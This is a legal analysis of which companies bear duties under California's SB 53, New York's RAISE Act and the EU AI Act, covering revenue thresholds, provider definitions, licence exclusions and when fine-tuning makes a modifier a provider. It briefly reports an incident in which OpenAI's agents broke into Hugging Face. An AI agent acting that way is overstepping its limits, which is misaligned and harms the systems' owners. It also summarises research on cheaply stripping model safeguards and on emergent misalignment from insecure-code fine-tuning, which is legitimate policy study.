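OpenAI and Anthropic each had billions of dollars of their own revenue in 2025, so for now both meet the $500 million test without counting affiliates' revenue. The definition of control matters much more for a lab that has raised a lot of money but sold very little.

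Safe Superintelligence, a lab co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $83 million, so $3 billion would cover about 36 runs. However many runs it completed, a lab in that position, with no sales and no controlling owner, would not count as large under the $500 million test, because money from investors isn't revenue.

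Interest on the money might count as revenue, since the statutes don't limit the term to sales, but interest alone would rarely reach $500 million. At 4% a year, $3 billion earns $120 million, and a lab would need about $12.5 billion in the bank to earn $500 million.

### The dispute over revenue as a measure

The revenue test came late in SB 53's passage. The July 2025 draft had no revenue threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). A later version set one at $100 million, and amendments in early September raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

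The test is mainly meant to spare smaller companies. The committee's analysis says it puts the stricter transparency duties on "better-resourced" developers while keeping basic duties for the rest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly says that the compute threshold identifies the riskiest models and the revenue threshold avoids burdening small firms. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens.

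Anthropic's argument explains the compute threshold better than the revenue threshold. The law already excludes small companies that haven't trained or started training a powerful model, so the revenue test affects only companies that have. SB 53's findings have the same weakness. They refer to sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier", but a low-revenue lab with a 10^26 model may well be at the frontier. Cost is the stronger argument for the revenue test, because a framework, regular risk assessments and quarterly summaries take staff, and a company with few employees would feel that expense more than Google would.

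*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, warned against this kind of test because generic measures of a developer's size could miss small companies with risky models and catch large ones that were only experimenting with AI. The committee's analysis reproduces this warning. The report also noted that revenue thresholds are common elsewhere in US law, such as in federal recordkeeping rules that exempt businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue.

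The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that passage when they asked the legislature to focus on "model risk, not developer size". Like the report, they used DeepSeek as their example. It is a poor example for this purpose, because DeepSeek's V3 model, the basis of the R1 model that made the company famous, falls below the state compute threshold regardless of the company's revenue. V3 used about 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, or about one-thirtieth of the threshold.

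A lab like Safe Superintelligence is a better example, provided it trains a model above the threshold. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article critical of the bill, argues that a model of that size is no safer when a lean start-up trains it. I find no good answer to this argument in the legislative record.

In SB 53, the California legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

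The complaint that the test catches too many companies is weaker than the complaint that it catches too few. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. These companies are frontier developers only if they train a frontier model, and the article acknowledges that nearly all will license one instead. More companies could be at risk of crossing both the revenue and compute thresholds as computing gets cheaper.

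The same article warns that a sharp threshold distorts companies' growth, as France's rules for firms with fifty employees do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some critics also fear companies will arrange their operations to keep their revenue below $500 million. Holding back sales would make little sense for an AI lab, since the lost revenue would probably far exceed the cost of writing a framework. Splitting the business among subsidiaries wouldn't work, because the affiliate rule combines their revenue.

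A lab could stay below the $500 million threshold by dealing with an independent company. If an unaffiliated reseller collected $900 million from customers and passed on $450 million, the lab would stay below the threshold if its accounts showed only its share. A bank could also pay a small independent lab $200 million to train a model. The fee would count toward the lab's total, but the bank's revenue wouldn't.

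The choice of measure changes which companies face the full set of duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) observed when New York still planned to use training costs. Under the final law, a start-up with an expensive model and no sales is in the lower tier. A corporate group with $10 billion in revenue that trained a model for $83 million would have been outside the June 2025 bill, but its lab is a large frontier developer under the final law.

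Spending on AI is another possible measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. This test would cover a well-funded lab with no sales and exclude a bank that trained one modest model. It would also cover fast-growing labs sooner, because planned spending counts.

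A spending test also has problems. Someone has to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research, and outsiders can check a private lab's budget less easily than a public company's revenue. Companies could also split the spending among several entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have tools for this, including the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. But their sample wording has no affiliate rule, so a legislature that used it would need to add one and should define "control" in it.

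California's yearly review of the definitions could reopen the question. One aim of the review under SB 53 is for "large frontier developer" to apply to "well-resourced" developers, and a lab with $3 billion in the bank and no customers fits that description. Public comment for the first review closed on 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

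## The European Union: the company that puts the model on the market

The EU's test does not depend on revenue or affiliates. A lab with $3 billion in the bank and no customers has the same kind of duties as Google once both offer comparable models in Europe. Until the lab offers a model there, it normally has no such duties, however much it trains. If it finishes training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for research in its California offices, it is a frontier developer under SB 53 but probably not a provider in the EU.

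Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a company is a provider if it develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", whether or not it charges for it. The definition also covers individuals, public authorities and any "other body", so a government ministry can be a provider. New York's definition of a person leaves out public bodies.

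"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, which can include offering a free download. A cloud company that adds a model to its European catalogue a month after the developer's European launch is not placing it on the market, because the developer has already supplied it there.

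*Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a guide by the law firm Weil, points out that these terms come from EU product law. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on that law, treats an activity as commercial if it takes place in a business-related context. A nonprofit can meet that test, but a hobbyist who occasionally gives something away normally doesn't.

The definition of a provider is slightly ambiguous. Read literally, the requirement to place a model on the market could apply only to those who have a model developed for them, which would make anyone who develops a model a provider. This rarely matters, because Article 2(1)(a) limits the Act's rules on models to providers that place them on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments left all of this wording unchanged.

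### The Commission's guidelines

The Act has no worked examples, so the main source for them is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Paragraphs 49 to 59 cover who counts as the provider.

If company A has company B develop a model on its behalf and A puts the model on the market, A is the provider. B has no provider duties for that model, even though it did all the training.

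If a lab uploads its model to a repository that another company runs, such as Hugging Face, the lab is the provider and the other company only hosts the files.

If several organisations develop a model for a consortium that then releases it, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case. Two companies might escape California's definition by splitting a training run, but this would not help them in the EU, where the provider's own share of the computing does not matter. It is less clear who would pay a fine if the provider were a consortium with no legal personality.

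A lab that plans a European release may have to notify the Commission long before it places the model on the market. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of making it. A lab that starts such a run in March for release in August would therefore notify by about March. This early duty is in some tension with Article 2(8), which excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market. But the Commission's reading has good support in Article 52, which expressly requires notification once a provider knows that a model *will* meet the threshold.

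### Chatbots, apps and internal use

Under the guidelines, a company can place a model on the market by offering it through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or a copy on a customer's own servers, or by including it in a chatbot or mobile app. A company that offers Europeans only a chatbot built on its own model is therefore the provider of both the model and the chatbot, and has any duties the Act attaches to each.

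Under the Commission's last example, a model also counts as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to offering a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that screens every request to a lab's European chatbot for misuse would probably count as essential. A model that ranks job applicants in Dublin would affect people's rights. A model that only helps researchers design its successor is much harder to classify.

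This example has a weak basis in the Act's definitions. A company that uses its own model doesn't obviously supply it to anyone, and the Act's term that covers own use, "putting into service", applies only to AI systems, not to models. The Commission relies instead on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital exempts a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The Commission infers that other internal uses are covered. This is a reasonable reading of what the legislators intended, but a recital can't override the operative text.

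*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four arguments for applying the Act to internal use and considers objections to them. In its summary, Apollo Research accepts that it remains uncertain whether the Act covers internal use of general-purpose models, partly because Article 2(1)(a) refers only to placing them on the market.

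The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows why the question matters. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own report gave an "internal-only research model" the broadest confirmed role in the incident, and warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. If OpenAI used that model only for research, it could argue that it never supplied the model to anyone, and that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission would have a better case if ChatGPT also depended on work the model did. Apollo Research's reading of Article 2(8) would also help the Commission, because it limits the article's protection to the period before any deployment, internal or external.

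### When a model reaches the EU through another company

Many models reach Europe inside somebody else's product. Suppose a lab in Seoul supplies a model to an app maker, which builds it into a writing assistant and sells the assistant in France. The guidelines identify the model's provider in steps:

1. If the lab first supplied the model to the app maker in the EU, it placed the model on the market at that point and is the provider. The app maker may be the provider of the writing assistant, which is an AI system, but not of the model.
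2. If the lab supplied the model outside the EU, say to an app maker in Toronto, the model counts as placed on the EU market when the writing assistant arrives there. The lab is still the provider.
3. If the lab had clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU, including in products meant for the EU, the app maker is the provider instead.

In the second case, the lab becomes a provider because of its customer's decision. It may not know about the French launch, although it should have appointed its EU representative beforehand. A lab that wants to avoid this has to explicitly exclude the EU in its contracts.

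In the third case, the app maker would owe the full set of provider duties for a model it didn't train, including a public summary of training data that it may never have seen. The Commission limits the documentation duties of companies that modify a model to the modification itself, but it sets no such limit for a company that becomes a provider through an exclusion clause. If the model had systemic risk, the app maker would also have to evaluate it and secure its weights. Few app makers could do this without the lab's help, so the exclusion is likely to keep the model out of Europe.

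### Licences from Meta and Tencent

Meta's acceptable use policies for the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models only partly exclude the EU. They deny individuals domiciled in the EU, and companies with their principal place of business there, rights to the multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. The restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain these models.

Meta's licence allows a Texas company to build Llama 4 into an app and offer it to customers in Spain. The Commission's guidelines require an exclusion of the model's distribution and use in the EU, but the licence only restricts who may build with the model and expressly leaves room for some European use. It therefore probably doesn't meet the Commission's standard, and Meta would be the provider once the app was offered in Spain. Meta would also be the provider if it put the model into its own European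 products, regardless of the licence.

The result is less clear if a German company uses Llama 4 without permission and is the first to bring it to the EU market. Meta clearly excluded that company but not the EU as a whole, and the guidelines don't mention partial exclusions. If the Texan app had arrived first, Meta would already be the provider, and the German company's breach of the licence wouldn't change that. The date of the first lawful product may also affect the compliance deadline, because Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and models that reached the EU market before 2 August that year have longer to comply.

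Tencent, the Chinese technology company, wrote a much stronger exclusion into its 2024 licence for Hunyuan-Large, which forbids any use or distribution of the model in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. If a Toronto app maker ignored the licence and sold a product in France that contained the model, the app maker would very probably be the provider, and it would also be in breach of its contract with Tencent.

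A lab might still undermine a strong clause, for example by giving technical support to a customer it knew was selling in Germany. The guidelines require the exclusion to be clear and unequivocal, but don't specify whether the lab must also enforce it.

### The legal force of the guidelines

The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them can expect a dispute. It could challenge a fine in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A company that follows them is in a better position because, under EU case law, the Commission generally can't depart from its own published rules of conduct without giving good reasons.

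The rule for models that arrive through another company is one of the parts of the guidelines more open to challenge. The Commission says the rule is needed to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the EU complies with the Act. That aim is sensible, but both halves of the rule fit the definitions poorly. A lab that sold a model to one customer in Toronto, for use in Canada, did not obviously supply it for use in the EU. The Commission's argument is stronger if the licence was worldwide, because the lab then permitted European use.

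The rule is even harder to justify when applied to an app maker that ignores an exclusion. Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and the app maker only brought it to the EU. EU product law usually fills this kind of gap by giving duties to importers and distributors, but the AI Act defines both roles only for AI systems. If a court rejected this part of the rule, the model might have no provider, and only the Act's rules on AI systems would apply to the app.

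The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology, the market and enforcement develop. In May 2026, its guidelines page still had only the July 2025 version, and no news of a revision had appeared by early December.

### A model built by one company and sold under another's brand

Suppose a phone maker pays a lab a fixed price to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then sells access to the model in Europe and the United States under its own brand. In California and New York, the lab is the frontier developer because it trained the model, and the phone maker probably isn't one. In the EU, the phone maker is the provider because it had the model developed and sells it under its own brand.

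The lab would hold most of the information the phone maker needs to meet its duties. The Act doesn't require the lab to share that information, because the lab isn't the provider, so the phone maker should secure a right to it in the contract before training starts.

The answer changes if the lab had already trained the model for its own business and only licensed it to the phone maker, because then the phone maker hasn't had a model developed. If the lab supplied the finished model to the phone maker in the EU, that was the model's first supply there, and the Commission would treat the lab as the provider. The lab could have supplied the model to the phone maker under its own name even though consumers would never see that name.

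The guidelines don't cover rebranding directly. Article 25 of the Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI *system* if it puts its name on one already on the market. The Act has no such rule for models, which suggests that rebranding a model doesn't by itself transfer the provider's duties.

The table compares the results for a model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations and has the connection to New York that the RAISE Act requires.

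| Situation | Provider in the EU | Frontier developer in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A phone maker orders a new model from a lab for a fixed price and sells it as its own | Phone maker | Lab |
| A phone maker licenses a lab's finished model in the EU and rebrands it | Probably the lab | Lab |
| An app maker brings a lab's model to the EU despite a clear exclusion | App maker, under the guidelines | Lab |
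| A consortium's members train a model together and release it | Usually the coordinator | Unclear in California; probably the members as a group in New York |
| A lab trains a model and uses it only for its own research | Probably nobody | Lab |

Apple may be a real example. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of foundation models would be based on Google's Gemini models. If those models run in products that Apple sells in the EU, their provider depends on what each company did. If Apple commissioned a new model from Google, Apple is the provider. If Apple put an existing Gemini model into its Siri assistant, Google is probably the provider of the model and Apple is responsible for the assistant. If Apple retrained a Gemini model itself, its status depends on the rules for modified models. In California and New York, Google would be the frontier developer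 of any of these models it trained above the threshold, whatever Apple called the model.

Apple hasn't visibly presented itself as a provider. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index of training-data summaries from AIAL, a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists no Apple summary as either published or missing. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did not list Apple as a signatory in September 2026. Google appears in both places. This fits the view that Google is the provider, but the evidence is weak because signing the Code is voluntary and the researchers describe their list of missing summaries as preliminary.

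### Which companies have come forward

By early December 2026, the index listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that its researchers think need one. Companies that have published summaries include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Tencent's summary is for Hy3, a later model than Hunyuan-Large. Meta has published summaries for three of its Muse models, although it has not signed the Code. The Commission's list had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter.

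Both lists use names such as "Google" and "OpenAI", which don't identify a legal person. "Google" could mean Google LLC, an Irish subsidiary or the parent company, Alphabet, and only the legal person that meets the definition is the provider. According to the law firm Shoosmiths, the official template for the summaries includes the provider's identity, so the summaries are the natural place to look for a company's full legal name. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* explains that there is no public register and that providers publish the summaries wherever they like, so finding them takes work.

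The Commission needs to identify the company that provides a model, not just the brand, because if it later wants to fine a company, it will have to show that it has the right one. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

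Some of the listed providers are public bodies or joint projects. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs is listed as the provider of PLLuM, a Polish language model, and the Act includes public authorities among possible providers. OpenLLM France, a joint project, is listed as the provider of the Luciole models, but LINAGORA, the French software company that leads the project, signed the Code of Practice. The guidelines allow either the consortium or its coordinator to be the provider, so neither entry is necessarily wrong.

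A published summary doesn't prove that its publisher is the provider. Microsoft published one for MAI-DS-R1, its retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Microsoft may have published the summary as a precaution, or because it publishes one for most of its models.

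## When modifying a model makes a company its provider in the European Union

The AI Act does not contain the one-third figure, and it addresses modified general-purpose models only in its preamble. According to recital 97, companies may modify or fine-tune such models "into new models". Under recital 109, a company that does so should have duties only for its modification. It could meet these duties by, for example, adding its new sources of training data to the existing documentation.

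A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the result if it counts as a new model and the company places it on the EU market. If it is still the old model, the original developer remains the only provider. The Act doesn't specify when a modified model becomes a new one. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system it substantially modifies, but, as with rebranding, this rule doesn't cover models.

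On a broad reading of recital 97, a hospital-software maker would become a provider as soon as it trained somebody else's model on some medical text. Many other companies would become providers in the same way. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face alone, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

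### The one-third test

Under paragraphs 60 to 71 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier is a company that changes a model and is neither the original provider nor acting for it. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes this idea from the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

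Compute is the indicator of a significant change. A company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. This is equivalent to more than a quarter of the combined total, which is easier to compare with companies' disclosures because they tend to give shares of the total.

For ordinary further training, the test in effect compares amounts of data, because the number of parameters stays the same and cancels out of the compute formula. If a lab trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens to exceed the threshold. The European Commission chose a relative threshold partly because a fixed one would treat the same dataset differently depending on the size of the model.

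The hospital-software maker uses far too little compute to become a provider. Suppose it starts with a model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time and took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training that model further on a billion tokens of medical text would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of the compute that would make the company a provider.

The threshold is only indicative, so a smaller modification could in principle make a company a provider if it changed the model's capabilities or systemic risk enough. But the guidelines give no example of one, and the European Commission's FAQ page says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with crossing the one-third threshold. A company below the threshold can probably rely on that for now.

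### What to count

The guidelines set out two ways of counting compute. For a model without systemic risk, only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts. For a model with systemic risk, or to find out whether a model has it, the count covers nearly all the compute that improved the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. The guidelines allow a provider's estimate to be off by up to 30%.

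The difference matters for reinforcement learning, which can use much of its computing to generate attempts for the training process to score. Generating these attempts clearly helps improve the model, but it is debatable whether it "directly" updates the model's parameters. If a company's modification of an ordinary model relies heavily on reinforcement learning, whether the company becomes the provider could therefore depend on whether this computing counts.

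It is also unclear how to treat a series of modifications. If one company modifies a model four times, using 10% of the original compute each time, the better reading is that it has used 40% and is a provider, since otherwise it could avoid the rule by working in stages. The case is harder if one company modifies a model using 30% of the original compute, and a second company then modifies the result using another 40% of the original compute. The second company is over the threshold if its compute is compared with that of the first model, but under it if compared with that of the model it started from, because 40% is only 31% of the 130% already used. The guidelines refer to "the original model" without specifying which one that is.

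### When the modifier doesn't know the base model's compute

Many labs don't publish how much compute they used to train their models. If a company modifying a model can't be expected to know that amount and can't estimate it, under the guidelines it uses the legal threshold for the base model's tier instead. The company then becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of 10^25 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other base model.

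The table shows the effect. The costs assume the same chips as in the earlier examples, at $3 an hour.

| Base model | Line if the modifier knows or can estimate the base's compute | Line if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (about $830,000) | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (about $28,000) |
| Model with systemic risk, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (about $8.3 million) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (about $2.8 million) |
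| Model with systemic risk, 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP (about $167 million) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (about $2.8 million) |

For the largest model in the table, the fallback threshold is sixty times lower. If two companies each spent $10 million making identical changes to that model, only the one that couldn't find out the base model's training compute would be a provider. The lower threshold makes sense as a precaution, but it is unrelated to how much the model changed.

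The fallback also gives the original lab some influence over its customers' legal position. Providers must include their computing resources in the technical documentation they keep for the AI Office. The European Commission's description of the separate documentation for downstream companies mentions architecture and parameters, but not compute. A modifier planning a large project therefore has reason to ask for the compute figure in its contract. With an open-weight model, it can often estimate the figure from the number of parameters and training tokens.

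### What a modifier owes once it is a provider

If the base model is not classified as having systemic risk and the modified model's total training compute stays below 10^25 FLOP, the modifier's new duties are fairly light. It must document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data it used for the modification. The Article 54 rule on EU representatives applies as usual.

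A company has much broader duties if it becomes a provider by modifying a model that already has systemic risk. The guidelines presume that the modified model also has systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission and comply with all of Article 55. The Commission does not limit those duties to the modification, and it is hard to see how it could, because dangerous capabilities have to be tested on the whole model. Like any provider, the company can dispute the presumption, but it cannot cite its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

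A modifier can also become the provider of a model presumed to have systemic risk when the base model was below the compute threshold for that presumption. A company that starts from existing weights has to count the compute used to produce them toward its own model's total. If the base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification takes 3 × 10^24, the modifier is a provider because it has used 37.5% of the base's compute, and its model is presumed to have systemic risk because the total is 1.1 × 10^25.

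With slightly different numbers, it's possible that no company owes the upper-tier duties. Suppose the base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification takes 2 × 10^24. The total is again 1.1 × 10^25, but the modifier has used only 22% of the base model's compute, so under the indicator it isn't a provider. The original lab's model is still below 10^25. This can happen with any base model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still call the change significant, but it would be departing from its own indicator.

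### The original provider's later training

The one-third test does not apply to the original provider. Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run, and any later training by the provider or on its behalf is part of the same model. A lab can therefore use twice the original compute for reinforcement learning without creating a new model. A contractor that does this training for the lab is not a downstream modifier.

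The lab still has to keep its documentation up to date and add the new training compute to the model's total. If it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 4 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25 FLOP and the lab has to notify the Commission.

A lab whose model reached the EU market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, and that deadline also covers its later updates to the model. Another company that heavily modified the same model in 2026 and released the result would be the provider of a new model and would have to comply immediately.

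### Fine-tuning through an API

It isn't always obvious which company has modified a model. For example, many labs let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. The customer uploads examples and pays for the training, which the lab runs on its own machines. The customer can then use the custom model, but only the lab has the weights.

The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment, and a footnote adds that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the lab keeps the weights, there is a good argument that the lab is the modifier. The custom version would then be part of the lab's own model, and the customer would have no provider duties, however large the modification. A customer that downloads open weights and trains them itself is clearly the modifier.

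Control is a sensible factor because a company can't fulfil several of the duties without it. A customer that trains a model only through an API can't protect the model's weights from theft and may not be able to repair a safeguard that its training has damaged. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its changes than one that works through an API. The API customer may also not know how much compute its training used, which would make the one-third test hard to apply.

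### Cursor's Composer models

The company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool, is one of the few to have disclosed how much of the compute used to train a model was its own. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the base of its Composer 2 model as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Cursor continued training Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions.

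Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports him as describing a quarter of the "pretraining", which would be a narrower measure. The next version, Composer 2.5, uses the same Kimi base, and Cursor's product page, *Composer*, gives Cursor's share as 85%.

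Both shares are far above the 25% of the total at which a modifier becomes a provider.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's share of the total compute | About 75% | 85% |
| Cursor's compute compared with the base's | 3 times | 5.7 times |
| Compared with the one-third line | 9 times | 17 times |
| Rough minimum for the total | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |

This result doesn't depend much on how Cursor counted compute. Even if the guidelines excluded 85% of the compute Cursor used for Composer 2, the rest would still be more than a third of the base model's. Cursor is therefore very probably the provider of both models, assuming it offers them to customers in the EU. It sells them under its own brand, inside its own app.

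Composer 2 seems to be a general-purpose model, although Cursor could argue that it is too specialised in coding. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. But they treat code as a form of text, and Composer 2 also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web.

The companies' arrangements don't seem to change this conclusion. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor uses Kimi K2.5 through a training platform hosted by Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. That gives Fireworks some physical control over the weights. But Cursor designed the training and sells the resulting model as its own product, and nothing in the statement suggests that Cursor was acting for Moonshot.

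It is less certain that the Composer models have systemic risk. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, which Moonshot developed into K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, K2 would have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and K2.5 must have taken more. Adding Cursor's share of the compute gives the minimum totals in the table, both above the 10^25 threshold. If these totals are right, Cursor should have notified the Commission and has all the Article 55 duties, although Moonshot's base model may be below the threshold.

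Whether Composer 2 exceeds the threshold could depend on which compute counts. If half of Cursor's compute didn't count, the minimum estimate for Composer 2 would fall below the threshold, to 7.5 × 10^24. Composer 2.5 would still be above it, at about 1.15 × 10^25.

As a provider, Cursor would also have to publish a summary of the training data it used. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5's additional training data as undisclosed. Cursor may have published a summary later or somewhere obscure, so this doesn't prove a breach.

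The test may soon matter less to Cursor. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, and Cursor has told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and the ordinary definition of a provider will apply to that model.

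### Small changes with large effects

The Commission gives three reasons for setting the threshold at a third. A change of that size is likely to matter to regulators and to companies that use the model, it probably involves a lot of new data, and the original provider can't reasonably foresee its effect on systemic risk. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold in 2025, but more to do so as they used more compute.

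Compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. Safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, is a fairly small part of training, and undoing it can take little compute. Williams and colleagues review experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers removed safeguards at low cost while keeping most of the model's abilities. In one, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened the safeguards by accident. They also cite a 2023 study of techniques for improving finished models, in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Most of the techniques improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

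More recent experiments support the part of the objection about safeguards. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o through its API on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, the fine-tuning data would total only 6 million tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold would correspond to 5 trillion, more than 800,000 times as many.

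The evidence that training that takes little compute can add dangerous *skills* is more mixed. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning to improve its performance on biology and hacking tasks. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. OpenAI had an interest in that result, which is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. But it suggests that a small modification mostly brings out abilities the original model already has.

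If that is right, much of the responsibility belongs with the original provider, which should assess an open-weight model on the assumption that somebody will remove its safeguards. Article 55 can require this, but only for models with systemic risk. If a company strips the safeguards from a model below 10^25 FLOP, neither the company nor the original provider normally has any duty under the Act's model rules to assess the danger. Other laws, including criminal law, still apply. Williams and colleagues also found verifiable cases of real harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", though they point out that it is hard to prove a modification caused a particular harm.

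### Alternatives to a compute line

Williams and colleagues, writing before the guidelines came out, propose a test based on what the modifier did. It would apply only to models that the law already regulates. A modifier would have duties if it had knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its changes could create unacceptable risk. These reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register with the authorities and show either that it hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the problem.

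Compute would be just one warning sign in this scheme. The proposal's example of a line that a regulator might initially set "very high" is 10% of the compute that brings a base model under the rules. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10^24 FLOP. For a base model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the Commission's line is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 200 times higher.

The "unacceptable risk" test fits the danger much better than a compute test, but it would be harder to apply. A company can calculate its compute fairly mechanically, whereas a small company may be unable to judge whether a risk is unacceptable. Someone who removes safeguards to misuse a model is also unlikely to register. The test would work best against established companies that sell or host modified models and have something to lose from not complying.

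Another option is to put more duties on the original developer, such as testing how its model behaves after hostile fine-tuning, monitoring customers' fine-tuning jobs or vetting customers who want to make large changes. Williams and colleagues expect some rules of this kind to be necessary. Such rules work fairly well for closed models, but a developer can't monitor or cut off somebody who has downloaded the weights.

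Rules that apply only to the original developer also give it a reason to move risky work elsewhere. Williams and colleagues give the example of a lab that sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the lab itself is not allowed to use. The EU's test partly closes this loophole because it treats training done on the original provider's behalf as the provider's own. But if the subsidiary were acting on its own behalf and stayed below the one-third threshold, it would not be a provider.

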